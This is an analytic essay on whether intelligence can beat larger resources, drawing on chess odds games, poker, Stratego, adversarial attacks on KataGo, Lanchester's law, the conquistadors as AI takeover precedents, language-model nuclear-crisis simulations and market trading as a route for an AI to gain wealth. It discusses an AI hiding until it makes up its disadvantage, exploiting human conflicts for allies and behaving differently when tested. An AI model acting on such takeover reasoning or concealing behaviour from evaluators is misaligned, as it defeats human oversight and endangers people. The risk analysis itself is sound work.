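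## What games show about skill, handicaps, luck and hidden information

Games have complete rules, practice takes few resources, and nobody needs a laboratory or a skilled workforce to play. Machines already outplay every human at many games, so players can give a superhuman program a fixed disadvantage and count how often it still wins, which nobody can do with a war or a company.

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is d points above another's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

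expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, a lead of 400 gives 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. The rating formula is equivalent to Hirshleifer's contest formula with m equal to 1. If a player's strength is defined as 10^(rating/400), a player of strength a has an expected score of a/(a + b) against a player of strength b, and every 400 points multiply strength by ten.

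### An amateur with an extra queen

Strong chess players have long made games against weak ones interesting by giving odds, or starting with some of their own pieces missing. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal played Stockfish 14 with the program giving him odds. He put his own rating at about 1100 and the program's at 3549. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gives him about one chance in 1.3 million.

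| Pieces removed from Stockfish's side | titotal's lead in material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 30% | Lost 1 game in 10 |
| Two bishops | 18% | Won about half |
| Rook | 14% | Won about 1 game in 50 |
| Knight | | Lost every game he tried |

The two bishops were worth about 2,450 rating points to him. When Stockfish started without its queen, he tried to avoid blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, he started with 39 points of material against 30. Once both sides had lost their bishops and knights, he had 27 against 18, so his lead had grown from 30% to 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces to set traps with.

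By the same count, a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, but a rook advantage made far less difference. A rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game, so titotal spent the opening playing Stockfish on nearly equal terms. By the time he could use the rook, he had usually lost most of his lead. A resource that can't be used until late may be worth little if the opponent gains ground in the meantime.

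Extra pieces also help skilled players more. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master (the title below grandmaster), 600 points when that player is rated 1800, and perhaps 50 points for an average eight-year-old. If the same is true of conflict, humanity's larger resources would protect it only to the extent that people used them competently.

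titotal was answering a comparison by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, between people fighting a superintelligence and an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles argued that the details of such a fight are not worth studying because the amateur can't expect to win. titotal's games show that the amateur can win, given enough extra material. They are a much worse guide to how much is enough, because Stockfish isn't designed to play with pieces missing.

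### Playing the opponent

Stockfish chooses its moves as if the opponent will always find the best reply. This works well from an equal start. But when it starts without its queen, every move loses against perfect replies, so its method does little to favor moves that a human would find hard to answer.

Suppose a program must choose between two moves. The first sets a trap that four opponents in ten will fall into. The program has a 60% chance of winning if the opponent falls into the trap and a 2% chance if the opponent finds the right reply. The second, quieter move gives a 10% chance whatever the opponent does. If the program is designed to assume perfect replies, it scores the trap at 2% and plays the quiet move. If it is designed to predict human replies, it scores the trap at 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 2%, or about 25%, and sets it.

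Joshi (*Search-contempt*, 2025) built this idea into Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. The usual search keeps revising its estimate of the opponent's reply until it settles on the best one. Joshi's version stops revising after a few looks and keeps that early, imperfect estimate, but continues searching for its own best move. He compared the two searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

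| Positions searched per move | Wins, usual search | Wins, Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the usual search, the program played worse when it searched 25 times as many positions, because it spent the extra effort preparing for replies that this opponent would not find. More computation consistently helped only when the program had a realistic model of its opponent. According to Joshi, the new search also added about 150 rating points against people online.

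By then, several people had trained networks specifically for odds games, and the Leela bots that play online combine these networks with Joshi's search. The table shows some of the bots' results against strong players. "3+2" means each player has three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move.

| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Levy Rozman, international master | 5+3 | Lost 3–2 |
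| Queen, for the opponent's knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3+1 | Lost 20–14 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | 3+2 | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3+2 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Club players and masters, average rating 2166 | 90+30 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Knight | Alexei Sarana, a top player | 3+1 | Won 12.5–0.5 |

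Kaufman, who runs the bots on his home computers, reported Nakamura's results in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) and those of Rozman and Sarana in a forum thread, *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. Xiong's win in March 2026 is the latest of these matches. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), several other grandmasters and nine international masters had tried for the same $300 prize. Only Felix Xie, an international master, came close to an even score at that time limit, scoring 25 to Leela's 32.

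The odds bots avoid exchanging pieces, whereas titotal sought exchanges. Kaufman thinks the side with less material should avoid them against any opponent, since being behind by nine to eight is better than being behind by five to four. He also corrects the usual piece values, which suit the endgame. For the start of the game, counting one particular pawn as 1, he values a rook at about 4, a bishop at 3.5 and a queen at 8. On this scale two bishops are worth nearly as much as a queen, which helps to explain why titotal did so much better with two-bishop odds than with rook odds.

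### Time to think

Most of these games were very fast. In the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objects that such games prove little, because people make simple oversights when hurried. Kaufman replies that longer games would lower the bots' ratings by several hundred points.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports the best test of this so far, a match at rook odds with 90 minutes a player. Leela's results there correspond to a rating of 2321, compared with 2909 in the fast games against top grandmasters. Part of this gap comes from the choice of opponents. Many of the players in Jerusalem were young and probably better than their ratings, and Leela performed at 2417 against the titled players. Even so, the extra time clearly helped the humans. Winning was still hard, since nobody won at rook odds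 with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by the chess site Lichess.

Kaufman estimates that in slow games against the chess engine Leela, an international master rated about 2400 would have an even match if Leela started without a rook, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 would have one if it started without a knight. In fast games, Leela can beat almost anyone without a rook, and a person needs to be close to international master level to break even when it starts without its queen. Superhuman skill is therefore worth between a knight and a queen against good players, and more in fast games than in slow ones.

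These results let us estimate roughly how much modelling the opponent helps an engine. With an extra queen, titotal scored 90% against Stockfish, so a player about 380 points weaker, rated around 700, might have broken even. Breaking even against Leela in fast games takes a rating of about 2400. If we attribute 600 points of this 1,700-point difference to the time limit, about 1,100 remain for modelling the opponent. The calculation mixes rating scales and relies on one amateur's ten games, but the effect is too large for either to explain.

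According to Joshi, even top engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 at odds before 2023. Kaufman writes that he does not think anyone imagined, when the odds project began, that it would be crushing grandmasters at rook odds. Lifelong experts had misjudged how large a handicap would protect a human player, and the error lasted until somebody built a program for odds games. This is a reason to distrust intuitions about how much of an advantage people need over a machine.

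In the same games, a player who is up a queen for a knight has a winning position, so Leela cannot win, or even draw, unless that player makes a mistake. The organisers exclude anybody they suspect of using an engine, because a person with an ordinary chess program could win with so large an advantage. titotal similarly concludes that people working with a weaker AI they can control might defeat a smarter one they cannot.

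### How long luck can hide skill

Unlike chess, poker involves chance, because the cards are shuffled. In January 2017 Libratus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. It won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, where the big blind is a compulsory bet that serves as the game's unit of money. In 2019 their program Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won about 0.048 big blinds per hand after a correction for luck.

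These are big winning margins for poker, but chance moves the result of a single hand by far more. If it typically does so by s big blinds and the better player's edge is e, the edge reaches twice its standard error after

n = (2s / e)² hands

If the standard deviation is 14 big blinds per hand, a plausible figure for two-player poker, it takes about 36,000 hands to distinguish Libratus's edge from luck. That would be 1,200 hours at a casino table dealing 30 hands an hour. If the standard deviation is 10 big blinds at a table of six, Pluribus's edge takes about 174,000 hands to distinguish from luck.

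| Hands played | Chance that Libratus is ahead | Chance that Pluribus is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 68% |
| 120,000 | 99.99% | 95% |

Pluribus played far fewer than 174,000 hands, so Brown and Sandholm used a statistical method that estimates how much of each result came from lucky cards and subtracts it. This reduced the typical variation to about 2.5 big blinds per hand and the number of hands needed to about 11,000.

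A player with little money may not last long enough for skill to matter. If the opponent never runs out of money, the chance that a player with an edge e and a stake of B eventually loses everything is roughly

exp(−2eB / s²)

With Libratus's edge, a player who starts with 200 big blinds has a 74% chance of eventually going broke. With 2,000 big blinds, the chance is 5%. Libratus did not face this risk because each hand in the match began with fresh stacks. A machine that started with few resources, where luck plays a large part, would not have that protection. It would have to keep its early bets small or find bets with better odds.

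### Hidden information

Military planners can't see most of what their opponents have. The board game closest to this situation is Stratego, in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns what an opposing piece is only when it fights. A Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. DeepMind's program DeepNash reached the top three on an online Stratego platform, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), but the best humans remained ahead.

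*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that surpassed them and cost a few thousand dollars to train. One of its neural networks learned, by playing against itself, to suggest moves and predict who would win. Another learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from the game so far. Before each move, the program uses the second network to generate several plausible arrangements of those pieces, plays out its options against each, and shifts towards the moves that did well.

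Over three weeks, the program Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history. It won 15, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer could study its habits between games, but it did not adapt to him. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

Machines have also surpassed people at Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that its program beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18 after seven days of training on four graphics processors.

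| Game | Machine's score against the best humans | Equivalent Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 98%, calculated from the ratings of Stockfish 14 (3549) and Magnus Carlsen (2853) | About 700 |
| Stratego | 85% | About 300 |
| Generals.io | 74% and 64% | About 180 and 100 |

Machines also outplay people in games with hidden information, but their leads are smaller. This is partly because good Stratego players have to take risks and vary their play at random to keep opponents from guessing their pieces. Sokota and colleagues note that competent players therefore beat top players more often than they would in chess. The comparison with chess may also exaggerate the effect of hidden information, because chess engines have had decades to improve since they overtook people, while these programs are the first of their kind.

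### A superhuman player with a blind spot

Elo ratings give each player a single number, so they imply that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. Go provides an exception. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was playing at superhuman settings, but human amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

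The attacker's best-known trick is to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. People can learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, played without a computer's help and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions that contained the trap. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues, including Pelrine and Gleave, tested that defence and two others: repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. The defences stopped some known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trick.

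A program can thus be far better than people on average and still lose to a simple plan. Finding the plan took a lot of practice against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from its defeats. Developers could search copies of their own AI systems for weaknesses in the same way, but a system that detected it was losing might change its behaviour. People have blind spots too, and the odds bots win largely by finding them.

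### From the board to the world

In chess, both sides know every possible move. titotal accepts that the real world adds secrets, new technology, betrayal and far more strategies, and that all of these favour the more intelligent side. But the weaker side also gains options that a chess player lacks, such as cutting off the opponent's electricity or firing a missile at its server farm. titotal remarks that a missile approaching at 800 km/h is hard to outthink.

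Taking turns is another artificial restriction. Leela usually spends one or two seconds on a move and then has to wait for its opponent, however long that takes. In a real conflict the faster side can act again before the slower one has responded, at least where the actions happen on computers.

A handicap is less fixed in the real world than in chess. In an odds game, both players know from the first move that they are opponents and exactly what each of them has. One reader of titotal's post objected, in line with Bostrom's takeover scenario, that a hostile AI would stay hidden until it had made up its disadvantage. Chess cannot test this, because players cannot gain extra pieces before the game starts. Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and break alliances, comes closer to this kind of contest.

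Practice gives machines a much bigger advantage in games than it would elsewhere. By December 2025 the Leela odds bots had played over a million games, and their operators had used the results to improve them. Sokota and colleagues expect their methods to work on other problems for which somebody can build a fast, accurate simulator, but nobody has one for a society under attack. People would be just as unpractised in such a struggle, but if it had few rounds, they would have a better chance of winning by luck.

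Another reader pointed out that the computer opponents in many strategy games receive large hidden bonuses at the higher difficulty levels, and that people reliably beat them anyway. Here the humans are smarter than the program and overcome a big disadvantage in resources. But they often win by learning the program's habits over repeated attempts, so this too is evidence about a practised player facing a predictable opponent.

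We can't learn from chess how large an advantage in people, money and weapons would be equivalent to an extra queen. titotal thinks 30% more people would fall far short, because generals have often won battles while vastly outnumbered.

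## War and politics: friction, deception and numbers

Outnumbered armies sometimes win, but a general has much less control over an army than a chess player has over the pieces. Rain, for example, may make a battalion arrive five hours late.

### Friction

In *On War*, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz called such accidents, delays and confusion "friction". He compares a commander to a traveller who expects to cover two easy stages by nightfall, then finds no fresh horses, hilly country, bad roads and a dark night. These problems are easy to understand, but the traveller could not have calculated them in advance, and they make him late.

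Small risks add up over a long plan. If a plan has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each has a 95% chance of success, the plan works only about 36% of the time (0.95^20).

A good planner would not rely on such a plan. Suppose every step has a backup that also works 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, a step and its backup both fail only once in 400 attempts, and the whole plan succeeds 95% of the time. But the same cause can stop both, as when rain that delays the infantry also bogs down the cavalry. If half the risk at each step comes from something that would stop the backup too, the plan succeeds about 60% of the time. A ten-step plan without any backups would succeed about as often.

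A planner can also correct the plan while it is being carried out, but this requires reports from the field, and Clausewitz's examples of friction include fog that keeps a report from reaching the general.

*Concluding Remarks, Book 1*, a later chapter of Clausewitz's book, lists danger, physical effort, information and friction as what hinders action in war. A machine does not get tired or frightened. He also blames much friction on armies being made up of individuals, any of whom can cause a delay. Copies of one program might avoid some of this, but they would still have to deal with bad information, broken equipment, the weather and the human helpers they relied on at first.

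Clausewitz thought that people learn to handle friction only through experience, and he compared theorists who had never been to war to swimming teachers who had never been in the water. A machine planning its first war would also lack that experience, though its opponents might be just as inexperienced.

### Prediction, data and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that better prediction increases the value of the data it is based on and of the judgement that decides why a prediction matters. Both data and judgement may be scarce in war.

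Suppose an AI estimates a 90% chance that a lorry is carrying a missile launcher. Whether to fire depends on how bad it would be to hit a civilian lorry. If a commander thinks this would be 20 times as bad as destroying a launcher would be good, firing makes sense only when the chance is above 95%. The commander would still have to set that threshold even if the AI's predictions were more accurate.

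The enemy can also spoil the data. If it builds nine convincing decoys for every launcher, even a perfect reasoner looking at the pictures can give each apparent launcher only a 10% chance of being real. Doing better requires different evidence, such as a heat reading, which the enemy may also learn to fake. Such deception increases the irreducible error in an opponent's predictions. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect rivals to target each other's data and judgement, and they predict uncertainty and organisational friction rather than the rapid robotic wars others foresee.

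Their argument is about armies that use AI as a tool. A machine with its own aims would not need a commander to tell it what matters, so a shortage of human judgement would not limit it in the same way. It would still need good data as much as any army does.

More recent tests suggest that language models would be unreliable advisers on questions of judgement. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 nuclear-policy scenarios written by experts, half of them about how far to escalate a crisis. They varied the country the model was advising and asked every question five times, with the options in random order. On the escalation questions, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others.

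The models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. The researchers did not ask people the same questions, so we can't tell whether human advisers would be more consistent.

### Strength in numbers

Deception can help a small force, but a disadvantage in numbers may be worse than it looks. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described a battle in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit. Let A and B be the sizes of the two forces, and let α and β be the rates at which one unit on each side destroys enemy units. Then

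dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

Under Lanchester's square law, a force's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units. If two forces have A and B units with effectiveness α and β, their strengths are αA² and βB². Both fall at the same rate, 2αβAB, as the battle goes on, so the difference between them stays constant and the side that starts stronger wins. A force a third the size of its opponent therefore needs units nine times as effective to have an even chance.

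A larger force has two advantages, because it fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire across more targets. If 300 units fight 100 of the same quality until one side is gone, the larger force wins with about 283 left.

A good commander can reduce this disadvantage by dividing the enemy, which is one of the clearest ways for intelligence to make up for numbers. If the smaller force can fight the 300 in three separate groups of 100, one after another, its units need to be three times as effective rather than nine.

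The law holds only when its assumptions do. If soldiers fight one at a time in a narrow pass, or gunners fire blindly into an area, strength is quality times numbers, and a force a third the size needs to be only three times as effective to match its opponent. The law also leaves out surprise, supply and morale, although armies often run or surrender long before the enemy has destroyed them. It barely applies to an attack on computers, where one flaw can open thousands of machines at once.

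Where the square law does hold, greater numbers help more than better thinking. Doubling the quality of every drone in a fleet doubles the fleet's strength, while doubling the number of drones quadruples it. A machine that controlled factories could benefit from this, but one that was just starting out would be outnumbered, so the law would work to its disadvantage.

### Three conquests

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts, describes three cases in which a small force defeated much larger powers. He uses them to argue that one party could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined.

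| Leader | His own soldiers | Opponents | Local allies | Disease or civil war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the end | 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors in the final battle | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors | Smallpox |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 at first | The Inca empire, larger than the Aztec one | Some Inca generals and a puppet emperor | Both |
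| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | Rich trading states, some with more cannon than he had | Yes | Neither |

Kokotajlo thinks the invaders' technology was better, but not by enough to explain their success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He attributes the rest of the invaders' success to skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from earlier conquests. Pizarro seems to have copied Cortés's method of taking the emperor hostage, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for over a century.

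He concludes that an AI would not need godlike technology, or much greater cunning than its opponents, to take over the world. He imagines a war between two groups of people in which one group's AI advisers end up as the real rulers.

One reader objected that diseases from Europe and Africa were the main cause. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his successor before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths led to the civil war. The reader also pointed out that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Incas. Africans had immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas.

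The order of events in Mexico partly supports this objection. Cortés took the emperor hostage before the epidemic, but the people of the capital then rose against him and drove him out with heavy losses. He captured the city only after smallpox had spread and he had gathered a much larger army of allies.

Lanchester's law gives a rough idea of how much these allies mattered. Against 80,000 Aztecs, the lowest estimate for the final battle, 1,000 Spaniards alone would each have had to be 6,400 times as effective as an Aztec warrior. If disease had first killed nine-tenths of the warriors, the figure would still have been 64. In hand-to-hand fighting, where the ratio is not squared, the figures fall to 80 and 8. An eightfold advantage is conceivable for armoured men with horses and cannon, so disease could have been decisive in some battles. With 80,000 local allies, the two sides were about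 equal in numbers and the Spaniards needed no such advantage.

Spaniards made up about 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlan. Mexican peoples largely fought the war among themselves, yet the Spaniards came out of it as rulers by later breaking their treaties with their allies. Cortés had won those allies because they already hated Aztec rule, and a machine looking for human allies could likewise use conflicts that already exist.

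Albuquerque's conquests are the best reply to the objection about disease, since neither plague nor civil war helped him. But he aimed only to hold strategic ports, which is far less than ruling the states behind them. He also had better ships than his opponents and more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says that reading histories of the period has not changed his overall opinion.

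The invaders also fought among themselves. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's side fell into civil war. This weakens the hope that rival AIs would keep one another in check, because invaders can win even when they are divided.

These cases are good evidence that a small group can win without starting out stronger than everyone else. They are weaker evidence about intelligence, because nobody has shown that the invaders were cleverer than the people they conquered. Kokotajlo attributes their advantage in strategy to experience. He suggests that greater intelligence might give an AI the same advantage, but this is the point in dispute. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that the Spaniards' own accounts presented the conquest as a just war and portrayed local people as childlike, so these accounts are likely to exaggerate how easily the Spaniards outwitted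 them.

### Negotiation

Machines have shown some skill at winning allies. In 2022 Meta announced Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Cicero predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation, chose its own moves, and used a language model to write messages in support of them.

In 40 online games against 82 people, Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. An equal share would be 14.3%. This was a clear lead, but much smaller than a chess program's. The opponents were not a group of the world's best players, and they didn't know they were negotiating with a machine.

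### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the other's next move. Each then announced what it intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that acted more forcefully generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

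Payne also added friction by giving each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming a more extreme one. Only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

The models' success depended on whether the crisis had a deadline. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
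| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 held back in games without a deadline, which its opponents exploited, but became far more aggressive when there was one. In one game it was mostly restrained for 18 turns, then ordered a large nuclear attack that it described as strictly limited to military targets. Gemini had predicted conventional mobilisation. An accident then turned the attack into all-out nuclear war.

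The samples are small. If deadlines made no difference, GPT-5.2's wins would still split at least this unevenly about 6% of the time, and so would Claude's. The scenarios also differed along with the deadlines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

The models often recognised a danger without acting on it. Before another of GPT-5.2's attacks, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real one, but still forecast a threat rather than an attack. Opponents became less aggressive after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

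At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games, while the models that Jensen and colleagues tested recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of their answers about escalation. Part of the difference is that each game gives many chances to escalate. The two sides together made an average of about 31 choices per game, and a 2% chance of nuclear use at each choice would lead to nuclear use in about 47% of games. The rest of the difference may come from differences between the models or from Payne's rules, which rewarded escalation with territory.

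### What simulated opponents leave out

It is also unclear how well models can stand in for people. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices that groups of students had received in four crisis exercises. The models picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would match 17% to 33% of the time. By the second round, most of the models did little or no better than chance. A general who practised against such models could learn habits that would fail against people.

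Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence that said they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3. Without that sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models. With it, that number fell to eight, and civilian deaths had the largest effect on the other 12. A model's restraint in an exercise is therefore weak evidence of what it would do in a war.

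Each model in Payne's games played against another language model with similar resources, so the results don't show how much an advantage in thinking would help against a government with larger forces. The only friction was what Payne programmed, which did not include bad roads or officers who refused orders. The models also chose from a fixed list of actions, so none could win with a plan that nobody had thought of, which is how a superintelligence would win according to the argument from better thinking.

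## Markets: can better prediction buy unlimited wealth?

An AI too weak to win a war might try to buy what it needs. In many takeover stories, the AI starts by earning a fortune on the stock market, because this takes only a computer, an account and better forecasts than other traders. Its profits would depend on how wrong market prices are and how much it can trade before its own orders correct them.

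### Prices that already contain the news

The efficient-market hypothesis, as Knowledge at Wharton describes it, holds that share prices immediately reflect all available information. If so, nobody can profit from analyzing public news, because prices will have changed before they finish.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested a simple rule on American shares. The rule buys a share for a day after a headline reports better earnings than expected or a raised outlook, and bets against the share after bad news. It lost 0.067% per trade when it traded at the first market opening after publication. It gained 0.32% per trade only when a faulty test let it trade at the closing price on the day of the headline, which for 178 headlines was before the news was public.

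The efficient-market hypothesis cannot be exactly true. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) points out that if prices reflected all available information, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so nobody would do any and prices would have no information to reflect.

In their model, traders can learn part of a share's return in advance by paying for research, and the rest is unknowable. Traders who don't pay can still learn from the price, because those who do pay push it up when they find good news. Random changes in the supply of shares also move the price, which makes it a less reliable signal. As more traders pay for research, the price reflects more of what they learn, and the advantage from research shrinks until it only just covers the cost. Prices therefore stay slightly wrong, by enough for informed traders to recover what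 they spent on research.

In this model, cheaper research makes prices more accurate, so if many traders had similar AI, competition would remove much of what each could gain. Better information has a similar effect, because better-informed traders respond more strongly to what they know and their orders reveal more of it to everyone else. But the model assumes that anyone can buy the same information. A machine with insights that nobody else could get at any price would keep its advantage for longer.

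### How size limits profit

A large buyer pushes the price up while still buying. This market impact follows a simple rule. Let Q be the value of the order, V the value of the shares that change hands in a day, and σ the share's daily volatility, which is the typical size of its daily price change. The order then moves the price by about

σ√(Q/V)

An order four times as large moves the price twice as far. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) reports roughly the same pattern across markets, periods and trading styles. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) supports it with a complete survey of the Tokyo Stock Exchange.

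Suppose a trader knows that a share is worth a fraction α more than its price. This fraction is the trader's edge, and the profit on an order of size Q is

αQ − σQ^1.5/√V

The gain grows in proportion to the order, while the cost grows faster. The best order is

Q = (4/9) × (α/σ)² × V

and it earns (4/27) × α³V/σ². With an edge of 1%, volatility of 2% and a daily volume of $1 billion, the best order is about $111 million and earns about $0.37 million. An order of $222 million would earn only $0.13 million, and one of $250 million would earn nothing.

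The most profitable order pushes the price two-thirds of the way to its correct value. By the same formula, a rival who trades later on the same forecast has only a third of the gap left to exploit and can earn at most 1/27 as much.

Profit rises with the cube of the edge, so a trader with twice the edge can earn eight times as much. The table applies the formula to a trader who forecasts the next day's price move in this one share and always bets the best amount. The trader's skill is the correlation between forecast and actual move, from 0 (no skill) to 1 (perfect foresight). The calculation assumes price moves follow a bell curve.

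| Correlation between forecast and price move | Average profit per day |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | $590 |
| 0.1 | $4,700 |
| 0.2 | $38,000 |
| 0.5 | $590,000 |
| 1 | $4.7 million |

The dollar returns to better prediction rise steeply here until the forecast is perfect. Perfect foresight would earn about $1.2 billion a year from this one share, and an AI could trade many others. Market impact therefore rules out unlimited wealth, but an AI could still make an enormous fortune.

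The lower rows are probably too generous. *Co-impact* (2018) finds that the square-root rule works fairly well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of a day's volume. The $111 million order is already 11% of a day's volume, and a trader who could foresee a 2% move would want to trade 44%. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) says the rule applies to orders carried out neither too fast nor too slowly. Other people would also stop trading as usual with somebody who always won. Much of tomorrow's price move depends on news that doesn't exist yet, so no forecaster could come close to a correlation of 1.

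An AI that starts with $10,000 places orders too small to move the price, but it has little money to bet. If it reliably gained 1% a day, it would take 3.7 years of trading to reach $111 million, and at 0.1% a day it would take 37 years.

Borrowing speeds this up and makes ruin more likely, because a short-term fall can bankrupt even a trader whose long-term predictions are right. According to News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026), the technology fund Situational Awareness grew to $45 billion before losing 67% in July 2026, when semiconductor shares fell and its lenders demanded more money. Its leverage had reportedly reached 400%. If that means four dollars of investments for every dollar of its own, a fall of about 17% would explain the loss.

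### The best human record

The strongest evidence that skill can beat the market for decades comes from the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, founded by the mathematician and former code breaker Jim Simons. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that the fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing years. The average after fees was 39.2%, according to Voronoi's *Jim Simons' Medallion Fund vs. S&P 500 Returns*. Luck is a poor explanation, because a fund with a 70% chance of a gain each year would have about a 1 in 63,000 chance of going 31 years without a loss.

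At 39.2% a year, $1 billion would grow to $1 trillion in about 21 years. Medallion has come nowhere near that because Renaissance limits the fund's size. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Unsolved Mystery of the Medallion Fund's Success* says it is open only to employees and a few others connected to the firm. Gregory Zuckerman, who wrote a book about Simons, counts the willingness to cap the fund among the firm's advantages. He also lists talent, better data and plenty of cheap borrowing, in comments quoted in The 7 Circles' *Renaissance*. Even Medallion's record, then, doesn't measure intelligence alone.

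Renaissance also runs bigger funds for outside investors, which have done less well. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) lists 2016 returns of 21.5% and 10.7% for two of them, and 25% after higher fees for Medallion, which was having a relatively slow year. The same two funds gained 4.5% and 14% in the first seven months of 2026, according to News Anyway. The funds may use different strategies, so the comparison is imperfect, but the firm has evidently not been able to match Medallion's returns while investing much more money.

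*Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) explains why great skill need not produce great returns for investors. In the model, returns fall as a fund grows, and investors move money to managers who have done well. Suppose a manager can beat the market by four percentage points with a very small fund, loses one point for each billion dollars invested, and charges a 1% fee. Investors keep adding money until the fund holds $3 billion, when its remaining advantage only covers the fee. A manager who starts with an eight-point advantage attracts $7 billion. After fees, investors in both funds do no better than the market, but the more skilled manager collects $70 million in fees instead of $30 million.

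If the first manager had only personal money to invest, the best size would be $2 billion, which would bring in $40 million. Renaissance made a similar choice with Medallion.

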